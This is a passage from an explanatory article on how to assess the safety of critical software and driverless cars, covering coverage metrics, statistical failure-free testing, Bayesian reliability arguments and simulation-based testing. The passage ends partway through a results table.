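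Their measure of association, Kendall's τ, is 1 if the suites rank in the same order by coverage as by faults detected, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. For statement coverage, τ was between 0.81 and 0.95. But larger suites tend to cover more code and detect more faults, so the researchers repeated the comparison among suites of equal size. Among these, the association was mostly low to moderate. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, τ dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the suite and the type of coverage.

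Inozemtseva and Holmes found that stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage, and suggested that aviation's MC/DC requirement might therefore raise costs without raising quality. Their data can't settle that, because they measured a similar criterion, not MC/DC itself. Their test suites also rarely reached very high coverage, whereas aviation expects full coverage. Some earlier studies had found that coverage and fault detection were related only at very high coverage.

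Holmes later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which rejects comparing suites of equal size. The researchers argue that developers usually raise coverage by adding tests, so coverage and size rise together. Holding size fixed therefore removes much of the variation in coverage, which is bound to weaken the association between coverage and fault detection. They also object that developers don't choose a number of tests and then pick that many at random.

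Their third objection is statistical. Studies of a single fault try to predict whether a suite detects it, and if nearly every suite does, there is little to predict. For one fault in the Closure compiler, the researchers had 6,068 tests, of which 23 exposed the fault. A random tenth of the tests includes at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time. This limits the correlation to about 0.56, so even a perfect predictor would look mediocre. The objection applies less directly to the 2014 experiment, which predicted the share of thousands of seeded faults detected, but the other two objections do apply to it.

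Chen and colleagues also built test suites for 231 real faults, adding tests step by step to increase coverage. The chance of detecting the fault rose with coverage, but so did the number of tests, and they note that this comparison alone can't separate the effects of the two. A developer who adds tests for uncovered code can therefore reasonably expect to find more faults, but a suite's coverage is a much weaker basis for inferring how many faults remain. None of this evidence comes from safety-critical software.

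### Why a neuron is not a branch

Code coverage is almost useless for a learned component. Processing a single photograph can run nearly every line of the code that implements a perception network, because the network applies the same multiplications and additions to every image. Researchers therefore looked for something inside the network to count. A neuron combines numbers from the previous layer into a single output. In 2017, the testing tool DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage, the percentage of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

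The analogy between neuron coverage and branch coverage is weak. A programmer writes a branch to deal with a particular case, and its instructions run only if the program takes it. A neuron produces a number for every input, and it counts as "activated" when that number passes a threshold chosen by the tester. Individual neurons have no requirements of their own, so activating one does not test a requirement. The network may also use many of the same neurons when it recognises a pedestrian and when it mistakes one for a shadow.

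The choice of threshold can greatly change the figure. In *Antidote or Placebo* (October 2026), Ren, Song and colleagues ran 5,000 ordinary texts through several language models built on the transformer, the design behind current chatbots. On Llama-2, neuron coverage was 97% with a threshold of 0.25 and 37% with a threshold of 0.75. On BERT, an older model from Google, the lower threshold gave 100%, so no further test could raise the score.

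The researchers then tested whether coverage responds to errors. They took texts that a model had classified correctly and made small changes, such as misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne", until the model gave a wrong answer. They also made similar changes that left the answer correct. If coverage were a good guide to errors, the first group should have raised it much more than the second. Across seven criteria, the first group raised it by an average of only 0.32% more, apparently meaning percentage points. On one criterion, which counts neurons whose output exceeds anything seen in training, the altered texts raised the coverage of BERT and similar models by 20.1 points when they caused errors and 19.4 points when they did not, so nearly all of the increase came from adding new inputs of any kind.

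Coverage did better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared a varied set of texts with sets made of many slight variations on a few of them. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks. It was also higher for sets with a balanced mix of categories in 30 of 33 comparisons. Coverage was only modestly useful for generating difficult inputs. Random changes produced 1,589 errors in 10,000 attempts. Guiding the changes by neuron coverage alone raised this to 1,604, and using a combination of three criteria raised it to 2,045.

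The result for variety depends partly on how variety is measured. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues had already challenged the expected order, which Ren and colleagues took from earlier work, in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* in January 2026. Using image networks, they showed that noisy copies of 100 well-chosen pictures can retain most of the full set's variety, at least as measured by the network's internal activity.

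Their main target was Neural Coverage, a leading criterion from 2023 that avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) ÷ 4 = 62.5, so the coverage figure falls even though the testers have run more tests.

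To deal with this, the criterion's designers ignore any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with +5 and −5 gives 25, and adding the other two raises it to 62.5. Starting with +10 and −10 gives 100, and the other two are ignored because they would lower it. When Kim and colleagues shuffled a standard set of test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest. The score also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Thresholds avoid the problems of order and falling scores, but nobody has a principled way to choose them. Coverage of driving scenarios, which developers often measure in simulation, at least counts things that can be written into a specification.

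### From coverage to a safety claim

A low coverage figure shows that much of the code never ran during testing, so the tests provide no evidence about it. Each gap also needs an explanation. In the satellite's software, some gaps arose because the testers had forgotten a case, and others because the specification had left out a feature. In a few places the code could never run, and the developers removed it.

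A high coverage figure does not support a claim about the failure rate of either kind of software. Coverage counts every branch equally, regardless of how often the software will use it or what happens if it fails. Suppose tests cover 990 of a program's 1,000 branches. The figure is 99% whether the remaining ten handle a display setting or the loss of a brake sensor.

A branch can also count as covered when the tests have tried only a few of the inputs that can pass through it. Suppose a fault in one branch causes a failure for one in 10,000 of the inputs that reach it in service. If the tests run that branch 50 times with inputs typical of service, the chance of seeing even one failure is about 0.5%. The branch counts as covered after the first run, and the other 49 do not change the figure. To put a bound on the failure rate, testers need statistical testing instead.

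## How much failure-free operation would be enough?

The best result that statistical testing can give is a run with no failures. A longer run supports a stronger safety claim, and the strictest claims require hundreds of thousands of years of failure-free operation.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose software fails with probability p in each trial, such as one demand on a reactor shutdown system, one hour of flight or one mile of driving. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, a tester needs enough trials that software with a failure probability of p or worse would have at most a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. Setting e⁻ⁿᵖ equal to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or about 3, so the tester needs about 3/p failure-free trials. For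 99% confidence, the number is about 4.6/p.

Statistical testing can demonstrate modest reliability targets. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) gives the example of the main software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The system was allowed a probability of failure on demand of up to one in 1,000 because the plant had other protections, including a hard-wired backup. Engineers eventually showed by statistical testing that it met this target. Such a demonstration takes about 3,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence (the 3/p rule), or about 4,600 at 99%.

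Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so the rule requires three billion hours of failure-free operation. Running day and night, a single copy of the software would take about 342,000 years to accumulate those hours, and 10,000 copies would take about 34 years.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a single death. (At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths, the distance would be about 250 million miles.) A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need about twelve and a half years.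 A commercial fleet of thousands would cover that distance much sooner, but the public would already be riding in it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

Cars safer than human drivers would also often fail this test. Over 275 million miles, cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would average three deaths. Cars twice as safe would average one and a half, and would have a 78% chance of at least one death, which would mean failing the test. Even cars ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. After one death, supporting the same claim would require about 435 million miles in total.

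### What a clean record predicts

The 95% in this calculation describes the test, but someone about to rely on the software would rather know how likely it is to keep working. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini calculated that probability for an observer who initially knows nothing about the failure rate.

Call the failure rate λ. The chance of running for t₀ hours without a failure is then e raised to the power −λt₀. The observer begins by treating every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule weights each value by that chance, so high rates lose most of their weight. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over these weights gives a very simple result:

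t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has a 99% chance of lasting another ten hours, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the software a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also considered an observer with some faith in the developers. In their example, she sees the software run for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. She can do so only if she gave it a 46% chance before the test, which means the test raised her estimate by four percentage points.

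### Why debugging does not close the gap

Real software does fail in testing, and programmers fix it, so a developer might hope that reliability climbs fast enough to make the long wait unnecessary. Reliability growth models estimate the current failure rate from the lengthening gaps between failures. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to test data from a command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Running time ÷ estimate |
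|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so testers remove them early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and testing can rule that out only if the repaired program runs for a long time without a failure.

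Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for one failure is 114 years. They then looked at debugging data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that pace continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

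They found one exception, for systems that rarely have to act. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs per second, so testing it over a working lifetime takes about that long. If a system receives one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, testers can cover the same million years of operation in about 16 months. Reactor protection systems are closer to this kind, which helps explain the success at Sizewell B. Driving is more like flight control, because the software has to act constantly.

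### Adding what the assessor already believes

An assessor usually has evidence beyond the test record, which may include the design, the verification results and the developer's earlier products. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence, but the usual method requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates. Nobody has evidence detailed enough to specify one, so an assessor who chooses a convenient curve is filling the gaps with assumptions. When the test produces no failures, those assumptions can determine the answer.

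Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor state only the beliefs she can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this value". Infinitely many prior distributions fit such a statement. The analysis uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion after the test, and the assessor claims no more than that.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to the RAND problem. Before any road testing, the assessor in the paper is 90% confident that a car meets an engineering goal of about one death in ten billion miles, 100 times better than human drivers. She has no view on how the other 10% of the probability is spread across higher death rates. She wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

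The least favourable prior puts all of the 90% probability exactly at the goal and all of the remaining 10% just above the human rate. A car only slightly worse than a human driver is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one, because a much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone during the test.

From there the calculation is short. A 90% belief means odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. If p is the human rate and g is the goal, n miles without a death multiply the odds by e raised to the power n(p − g). The required distance is therefore

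n = ln(19/9) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of the 275 million miles in the RAND study. The saving depends entirely on the starting belief. An assessor who is only 10% confident that the car meets the goal needs 476 million miles, and the two methods require the same distance when the starting confidence is about 50%. No number of miles can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor's stated belief is compatible with a car that meets the goal exactly.

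The two 95% figures also mean different things. In the RAND study, a car no safer than a human driver would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. For Zhao and colleagues, 95% is the probability that the car being tested is safe enough, given what the assessor believed beforehand. Their shorter test is very weak by the RAND study's standard. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, so most of the final 95% comes from the 90% the assessor started with.

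### What could justify the 90%?

Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources of confidence. The assessor could take earlier systems that passed similar verification and find the fraction that turned out, after long use, to have no safety faults. Failure-free simulation could add some confidence. The researchers put most weight on a simple safety subsystem that can bring the car to a safe stop. It has no learned components, and engineers can verify it by conventional means.

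For a car, little evidence supports the 90% belief, which concerns a rate 100 times lower than the one the test is meant to confirm. Confirming by driving alone that even one earlier model had met the goal would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a developer's track record, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives 90% after eight successes in eight comparable projects, but no developer has eight such successes with cars. The safety subsystem is a better basis for the belief, but it can respond only to dangers it detects.

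Even for conventional software, experiments have not shown that following a standard justifies a stated level of confidence. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an experiment to test a theory that makes this inference and uses the resulting confidence to predict failure-free operation. Until someone has such data for cars, driving 69 million miles is only a hypothetical requirement for the fleet, because it assumes that the 90% is justified.

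The method is more useful when the targets are modest. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles for farms or industrial sites, with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of one in 1,000. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the vehicles meet the goal needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to support the claim, compared with about 3,000 under the classical rule. Earlier vehicles could plausibly have driven far enough to justify that initial confidence.

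### When the arithmetic applies

All these results assume that conditions in service match those in the test. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) insist that the distribution of inputs must be identical in both, not just "very similar". They describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a critical product and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure. But the operating system's response can depend on the whole sequence and timing of inputs since it was switched on, and hardly any such sequence occurs twice. Ladkin and Littlewood could not see how anyone would show that the new product would produce the same pattern of inputs.

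Software can also depend on conditions that nobody thought to record. In another of their cases, a developer who had tried to avoid using GPS signals assured assessors that a program did not use them in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Years of failure-free operation with GPS available would not have exposed this dependence.

The miles a car drives may also not be independent tests. A thousand miles on one empty motorway are much less informative than a thousand miles in a thousand different places, and failures can cluster, as when a storm leads a car to misjudge one scene after another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied an assessor who has some doubt that tests are independent. They showed that, in the worst case, if she starts with too little confidence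 in the software, a long failure-free record will eventually reduce it further.

In a 2026 example by Salako and Muhammad, worst-case confidence rises at first as failure-free trials accumulate, but any doubt about whether the trials are independent eventually pulls it down towards zero. This happens because a clean run may mean that the software is reliable, or that it has been in an easy stretch where even bad software hardly ever fails. Reliable software still has some small chance of failing in every trial, so when a run becomes extremely long, the easy stretch can become the better explanation. The two models give similar results for longer when the assessor starts out nearly sure that the trials are independent and that the software is reliable.

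Finally, someone has to notice every failure. If the recording system detects only half of them, the fleet must drive twice as far to support the same claim. A death on the road is hard to miss, but a monitor that wrongly allowed a dangerous manoeuvre may leave no trace of the failure if the other driver happened to brake.

### After the first failure

A single failure can greatly increase the amount of driving needed to show that a system is safe. Suppose the assessor with the 90% belief wants to show a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. She needs about 190 million miles if there are no deaths. Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.9 billion miles if there is one death, which is about 20 times as many.

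The increase is so large because the least favourable prior changes once a death occurs. The assessor believes that a good car has at most one death in ten billion miles, but has not ruled out that it is far safer. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because of events such as a tyre bursting on a motorway. If good cars were that safe, a death would be almost conclusive evidence that this car was not one of them.

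Salako and Muhammad showed in August 2026 that the effect is stronger when there are two kinds of failure. They compared assessors who know whether each of a monitor's errors was a needless intervention or a missed danger with assessors who know only the total number of errors. All begin 90% confident that the monitor errs at most about once in ten billion decisions. As long as the monitor has made no errors, they all need the same number of decisions.

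Suppose the monitor makes one error, a needless intervention, after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who knows only the total number of errors needs roughly ten billion more clean decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who also knows the type of error needs about ten trillion, because she has to consider that a good monitor's rare errors might nearly all be missed dangers. If so, a needless intervention is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. The first assessor doesn't consider this possibility because she uses a single overall error rate. If the second assessor cannot defend any minimum rate for each type of error, no further amount of clean operation will restore her confidence.

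A deliberately cautious assessor can end up too optimistic in this way. Salako and Muhammad had stressed in an earlier paper, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim, body of evidence and statistical model. Their remedy for incomplete logs is to calculate the confidence for every possible mix of failure types and use the lowest. That can produce very pessimistic answers, and an assessor may find some of these mixes far-fetched. To exclude them, she would need evidence about how often each kind of error occurs, which the coarse log omits.

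### Starting again after an update

The 3/p rule applies to one fixed version of the software. Strictly, any change resets the count of failure-free miles to zero, which is a serious problem for cars whose developers keep retraining and revising the software. Developers would like to carry the old miles forward on the grounds that the new version is at least as good.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much this argument is worth. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles that the assessor with the 90% belief required. The distance that the new version must drive depends on how sure she is that it is no worse:

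| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The test fleet of 100 cars would need about ten months to drive the 19 million miles required to settle a 1% doubt about one update. At 80%, the new version has to drive more than twice as far as the old one did, because the assessor's 90% belief applied only to the old version and she has only a comparison between the two to support the new one. If she could defend the same 90% belief about the new version directly, 69 million miles would be enough and she could ignore the old record.

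At 80% confidence, driving the old version for more miles without failure reduces the failure-free mileage the new version needs up to a point and then increases it. An extremely long clean record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, which makes it harder to show that the new version is no worse.

The same calculation covers a move to a new city, with "no more dangerous" in place of "no worse". *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends the approach to a car that stays in one city while the seasons change. It combines the earlier record with weighted evidence from the new season, so less new driving is required. All these methods require a defensible reason to think the change did no harm. Engineers may be able to trace everything that a small correction to ordinary code affects, but retraining a neural network can alter its response to any scene,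 so 99% confidence that the change did no harm is much harder to defend.

### Should software have a failure probability at all?

Some engineers reject failure rates for software on principle, not just because they are hard to measure. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Tudor (2015) argued that software either works in its context of use or doesn't, and that calling its behaviour random is a mistake. Standards also differ on failure rates. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, while DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, warns against treating a software level as a failure rate. DO-178C also offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because its writers did not trust the available methods.

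In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) give examples of programs that run for a long time without failing and then are certain to fail. One program counts its own runs in a 16-bit counter, which returns to zero after 65,535 and makes the program fail. After 65,535 successful runs, the 3/p rule would put the failure probability below about one in 22,000, yet the next run is certain to fail. Another program cannot handle 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for about 35,000 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. They also note that a million copies running for an hour each provide no evidence that any copy will last two hours, although statistically this counts as a million hours of operation.

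Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that the example of the counter violates the method's requirement that trials be independent. To meet it, engineers have to reset the memory before each trial, as they do with some reactor shutdown devices, and the counter then never reaches its limit. On the leap-day example, Littlewood and Strigini called it a textbook mistake to test a date-dependent program without sampling all the dates on which it will run.

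The replies refute the claim that software cannot have a failure probability. Even Butler and Finelli, who were very pessimistic about measuring it, accepted that random inputs make a program's failures random. But the reply about leap days works only because everyone knows that the date is an input. It would not have helped the developer whose program depended on GPS without anyone knowing. A driverless car can have many more such hidden dependencies than a shutdown device that reads one signal and starts from the same state every time.

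Daniels and Tudor would rely instead on careful development, backed by formal methods where practicable. They observe that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service had been destroyed because software developed to DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is extraordinarily impressive, but note that this is itself a statistical argument from good practice. The record does not show that most of these systems achieved one failure in a billion hours, or that the standard was the reason.

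The count also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. Daniels and Tudor include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 among these. After a sensor failed, the flight control software pushed the nose down, as its specification required. A failure rate measured in service would have included both crashes.

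## Can simulation replace testing in the world?

A simulator can run hundreds of millions of miles without endangering anyone, and it can replay one near-collision a thousand times with small changes. The main drawback of the 3/p rule is the amount of driving it demands, and simulated miles can replace that driving only to the extent that the simulation matches the real world. Engineers can check the match against road data for near misses and other fairly common events. Fatal crashes are so rare that a direct check would take about as much driving as the simulation was meant to save.

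### Where scenarios come from

Most miles are uneventful even in simulation, so developers usually test scenarios, which are short situations such as another car cutting in. A scenario starts as a description in words. Engineers turn it into a template with a range for each speed, distance and weather condition, then pick values from those ranges to make individual tests.

Liu, Wang and colleagues did this for Autoware, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). They chose 14 driving skills with the help of an existing scenario library and compared the list with crash records from one Michigan county. The skills relate to crash types that made up 63.3% of the crashes reported there in 2021, so more than a third were of types outside the list. Two crashes of the same type can also have very different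 causes.

The researchers took the values from recorded driving. For the cut-in scenario, they extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset and described each by the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. They graded each combination of gap and speed difference by how hard the test car would have to brake, compared with what human drivers do. They then dropped the trivial and impossible cases and sampled the hardest of the rest most densely. This gave 36 tests, each run three times, and a single collision counted as a failure.

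Autoware passed all 36 cut-in tests but only six of the 14 skills. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it had a collision in 79% of cases. Results like these are useful to developers.

A pass is harder to interpret. The companion paper on method, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), attaches a confidence level to a pass by assuming that a car that passes one test will probably pass similar ones. Its cut-in example sets the chance of a hidden failure to zero in situations close to a passed test. Engineers can rely on a bridge to behave similarly under similar conditions, but learned components often lack this continuity.

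### When has a test list covered the operating domain?

Covering an operating domain means testing every relevant combination of its conditions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially as conditions are added. Suppose a cut-in template has eight factors, such as the weather, the light, the road surface and the speed of each car, and testers try five values of each. That makes 5⁸, or 390,625 tests, which at ten seconds each would take one simulator running in real time 45 days. Adding another car, with four factors of its own, raises the total to about 244 million tests and 77 years. One more car raises it to about 153 billion tests and 48,000 years.

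Testers can instead require only that every pair of values occurs together in some test, which takes a few dozen tests. But some faults, like the air-bag fault involving the car radio, need three conditions at once, and tests chosen to cover pairs may never combine all three. The choice of five values is also arbitrary, and tests at gaps of 10 and 15 metres will miss a fault that occurs only when the gap is between 12 and 14 metres.

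Even full scenario coverage would not give a failure rate, for much the same reason that full code coverage does not. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) express the overall probability of failure by multiplying the chance that the car fails in each kind of scenario by how often that kind occurs on the road, then adding the results. A coverage figure includes neither the chance of failure nor the frequency. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring the total volume of dangerous scenarios without their probabilities, which avoids the need for large amounts of traffic data. But two cars with equal volumes can have very different crash rates if one car's dangerous scenarios occur much more often.

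Planned scenarios also don't always find more faults than ordinary driving, as Zhao and colleagues show with a simple model. Suppose testers divide 10,000 tests equally among 100 kinds of scenario, and the car has one fault that affects only one kind:

- If that kind makes up one in 10,000 of the situations on the road, and the car fails in 2% of them, the planned tests have an 87% chance of exposing the fault. For 10,000 situations drawn at random from ordinary driving, the chance is 2%.
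- If that kind makes up a fifth of all situations, and the car fails in one in 1,000 of them, the planned tests have a 10% chance and the random ones 86%.

The second fault would cause 100 times as many failures on the road as the first.

### Sampling danger more often than it occurs

Importance sampling is a way to concentrate on dangerous situations and still estimate a true rate. It has four steps:

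1. Build a model of ordinary traffic from recorded driving, with a probability for each manoeuvre in each situation.
2. Raise the probabilities of the dangerous manoeuvres.
3. Run the simulation. For each run, divide the probability of its manoeuvres in ordinary traffic by their probability in the altered traffic. The result is the run's weight.
4. Add up the weights of all runs that ended in a crash, and divide by the total number of runs.

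Suppose an abrupt cut-in happens on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes in 2% of these cut-ins and never otherwise. The true rate is then two crashes per million trips. Testers make the cut-in happen on half of all simulated trips, so 10,000 trips produce about 5,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. They weight each crash by the cut-in's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000, or two per million. If they had simulated cut-ins at their real frequency, they would have needed about 50 million trips to see 100 crashes.

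The method works much less well for faults that nobody thought to sample. Suppose the car also crashes on one in a million ordinary trips, for a reason unrelated to cut-ins, so the true rate is three per million. The 5,000 simulated trips without a cut-in have only a 0.5% chance of including such a crash. If one does occur, its weight is about 2, and it raises the estimate to about 200 per million. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, but 99.5% of the time the testers would miss this fault and report a rate near two per million instead of three.

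Real traffic adds another difficulty, because a run's weight is found by multiplying together a factor for each choice the testers altered. If they double or halve the probabilities of 20 choices, the weight can range from about one millionth to about a million, so a few runs can dominate the result. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) reduced this problem by altering the behaviour of only one critical vehicle at a few critical moments, while all the other traffic behaved normally.

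In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues then trained a neural network to choose those moments and manoeuvres. Crashes are so rare that a network learns almost nothing about them from ordinary training data, so the researchers discarded the uneventful moments, which were more than 99% of the total. On a simulated two-lane highway, ordinary sampling needed 190 million tests of 400 metres each to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The new method needed about 91,000, roughly 2,100 times fewer.

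The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and estimated that ordinary testing would need more than 20 million on each. They claim speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times, and the top of that range comes from these track tests. The estimates can't be checked directly, because nobody could run 20 million track tests.

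Later studies cover city streets and commercial software. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues used the approach on a simulated town with roundabouts and signalled junctions, and estimated that Autoware would crash about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also found that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that related search methods found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where plain random simulation had found none. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of rare events caused by random variation in an AI agent's own actions, including some one-in-a-billion events.

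Unsampled faults remain a problem. Liu and colleagues decide which manoeuvres to make more frequent by using a model of human driving in place of the car under test. Situations that are easy for a person but hard for the software may therefore get little or no extra sampling. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of driverless-car crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

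### What the weights cannot repair

Feng and colleagues define "unbiased" as agreeing on average with their simulated traffic. Weights correct how often an event occurs within that traffic model, but an event missing from the model never occurs in the simulation. Their 2023 study mainly covered moving vehicles and road geometry, two of the six layers in a standard description of driving scenarios. Weather and temporary changes to the road belong to other layers. The traffic model in the 2021 study was based on highway driving on dry roads in daylight.

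Simulated road users may also behave unrealistically. In the cut-in tests on Autoware, the other car kept a constant speed and, once it began to change lanes, did not react to the test car. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises existing simulations for often leaving out a driver's emergency braking or swerving on noticing danger. This omission makes collisions unrealistically aggressive and could make the car being tested look less safe than it is. Simulated drivers who always make room could make it look safer than it is.

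In Liu and colleagues' simulated town, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is less impressive because their method includes adjusting how often simulated drivers make mistakes, such as failing to notice a neighbouring car, until the mix of crashes resembles the real one. The comparison also covers only people driving among other people, so it provides little evidence about how they would respond to a driverless car that brakes unexpectedly.

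Autoware over-reacted to the vehicle cutting in front of it in 81% of the tests it passed. On a busy road, the driver behind might run into it. If a test includes no following car and checks only for collisions, the over-reaction counts as a success, and no weighting of the collision results can reveal the problem. The researchers therefore graded caution separately.

Littlewood and Strigini's doubt about the test equipment can limit how much confidence simulation gives, however many runs are made. Suppose an assessor thinks a car is equally likely to be safe or to have a dangerous fault. She also sees a 10% chance that the simulator cannot reproduce the conditions that trigger the fault. An unlimited number of runs without failure would rule out only the case where the fault exists and the simulator can trigger it. The remaining possibilities are a safe car, which had a 50% chance at the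 start, and a fault the simulator cannot trigger, which had a 5% chance. The chance of a fault can therefore fall no lower than 5/55, or about 9%.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

Engineers increasingly build simulators out of neural networks instead of writing every rule by hand. A learned world model is a network trained on recordings to predict what happens after the test car acts, such as what its cameras will show and how other cars will move. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Of the 179 that tried to reduce these differences, 41 used generative methods to create or alter scenes and sensor data, and 29 modelled how other road users behave, some of them with networks trained on driving logs.

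Simulators trained on recordings of driving can reproduce detail that no programmer would think to include. But recordings of ordinary driving contain very few crashes, so a network trained on them has little basis for predicting the last second before a crash or for estimating the probabilities that importance sampling needs. The simulated image also has to cause the same mistakes in the car's perception network as the real scene would, and people cannot judge that by looking at the image.

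### How far simulated and real results differ

Simulators can mislead testers by hiding real failures or by producing failures that would never happen on the road. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both problems in one experiment. They drove a small model car round indoor tracks with obstacles and built a matching simulation. They tested two driving systems. One used a neural network to turn camera images directly into steering and speed commands, and the other located obstacles by lidar and then planned a path.

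The researchers also tried two hybrids. In one, the real car moved but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, they inserted virtual objects into the data from the car's real sensors. On an easy course, no runs failed in any setting. The table shows the number of failed runs on a harder course and in an unfamiliar room.

| System and course | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
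|---|---|---|---|---|
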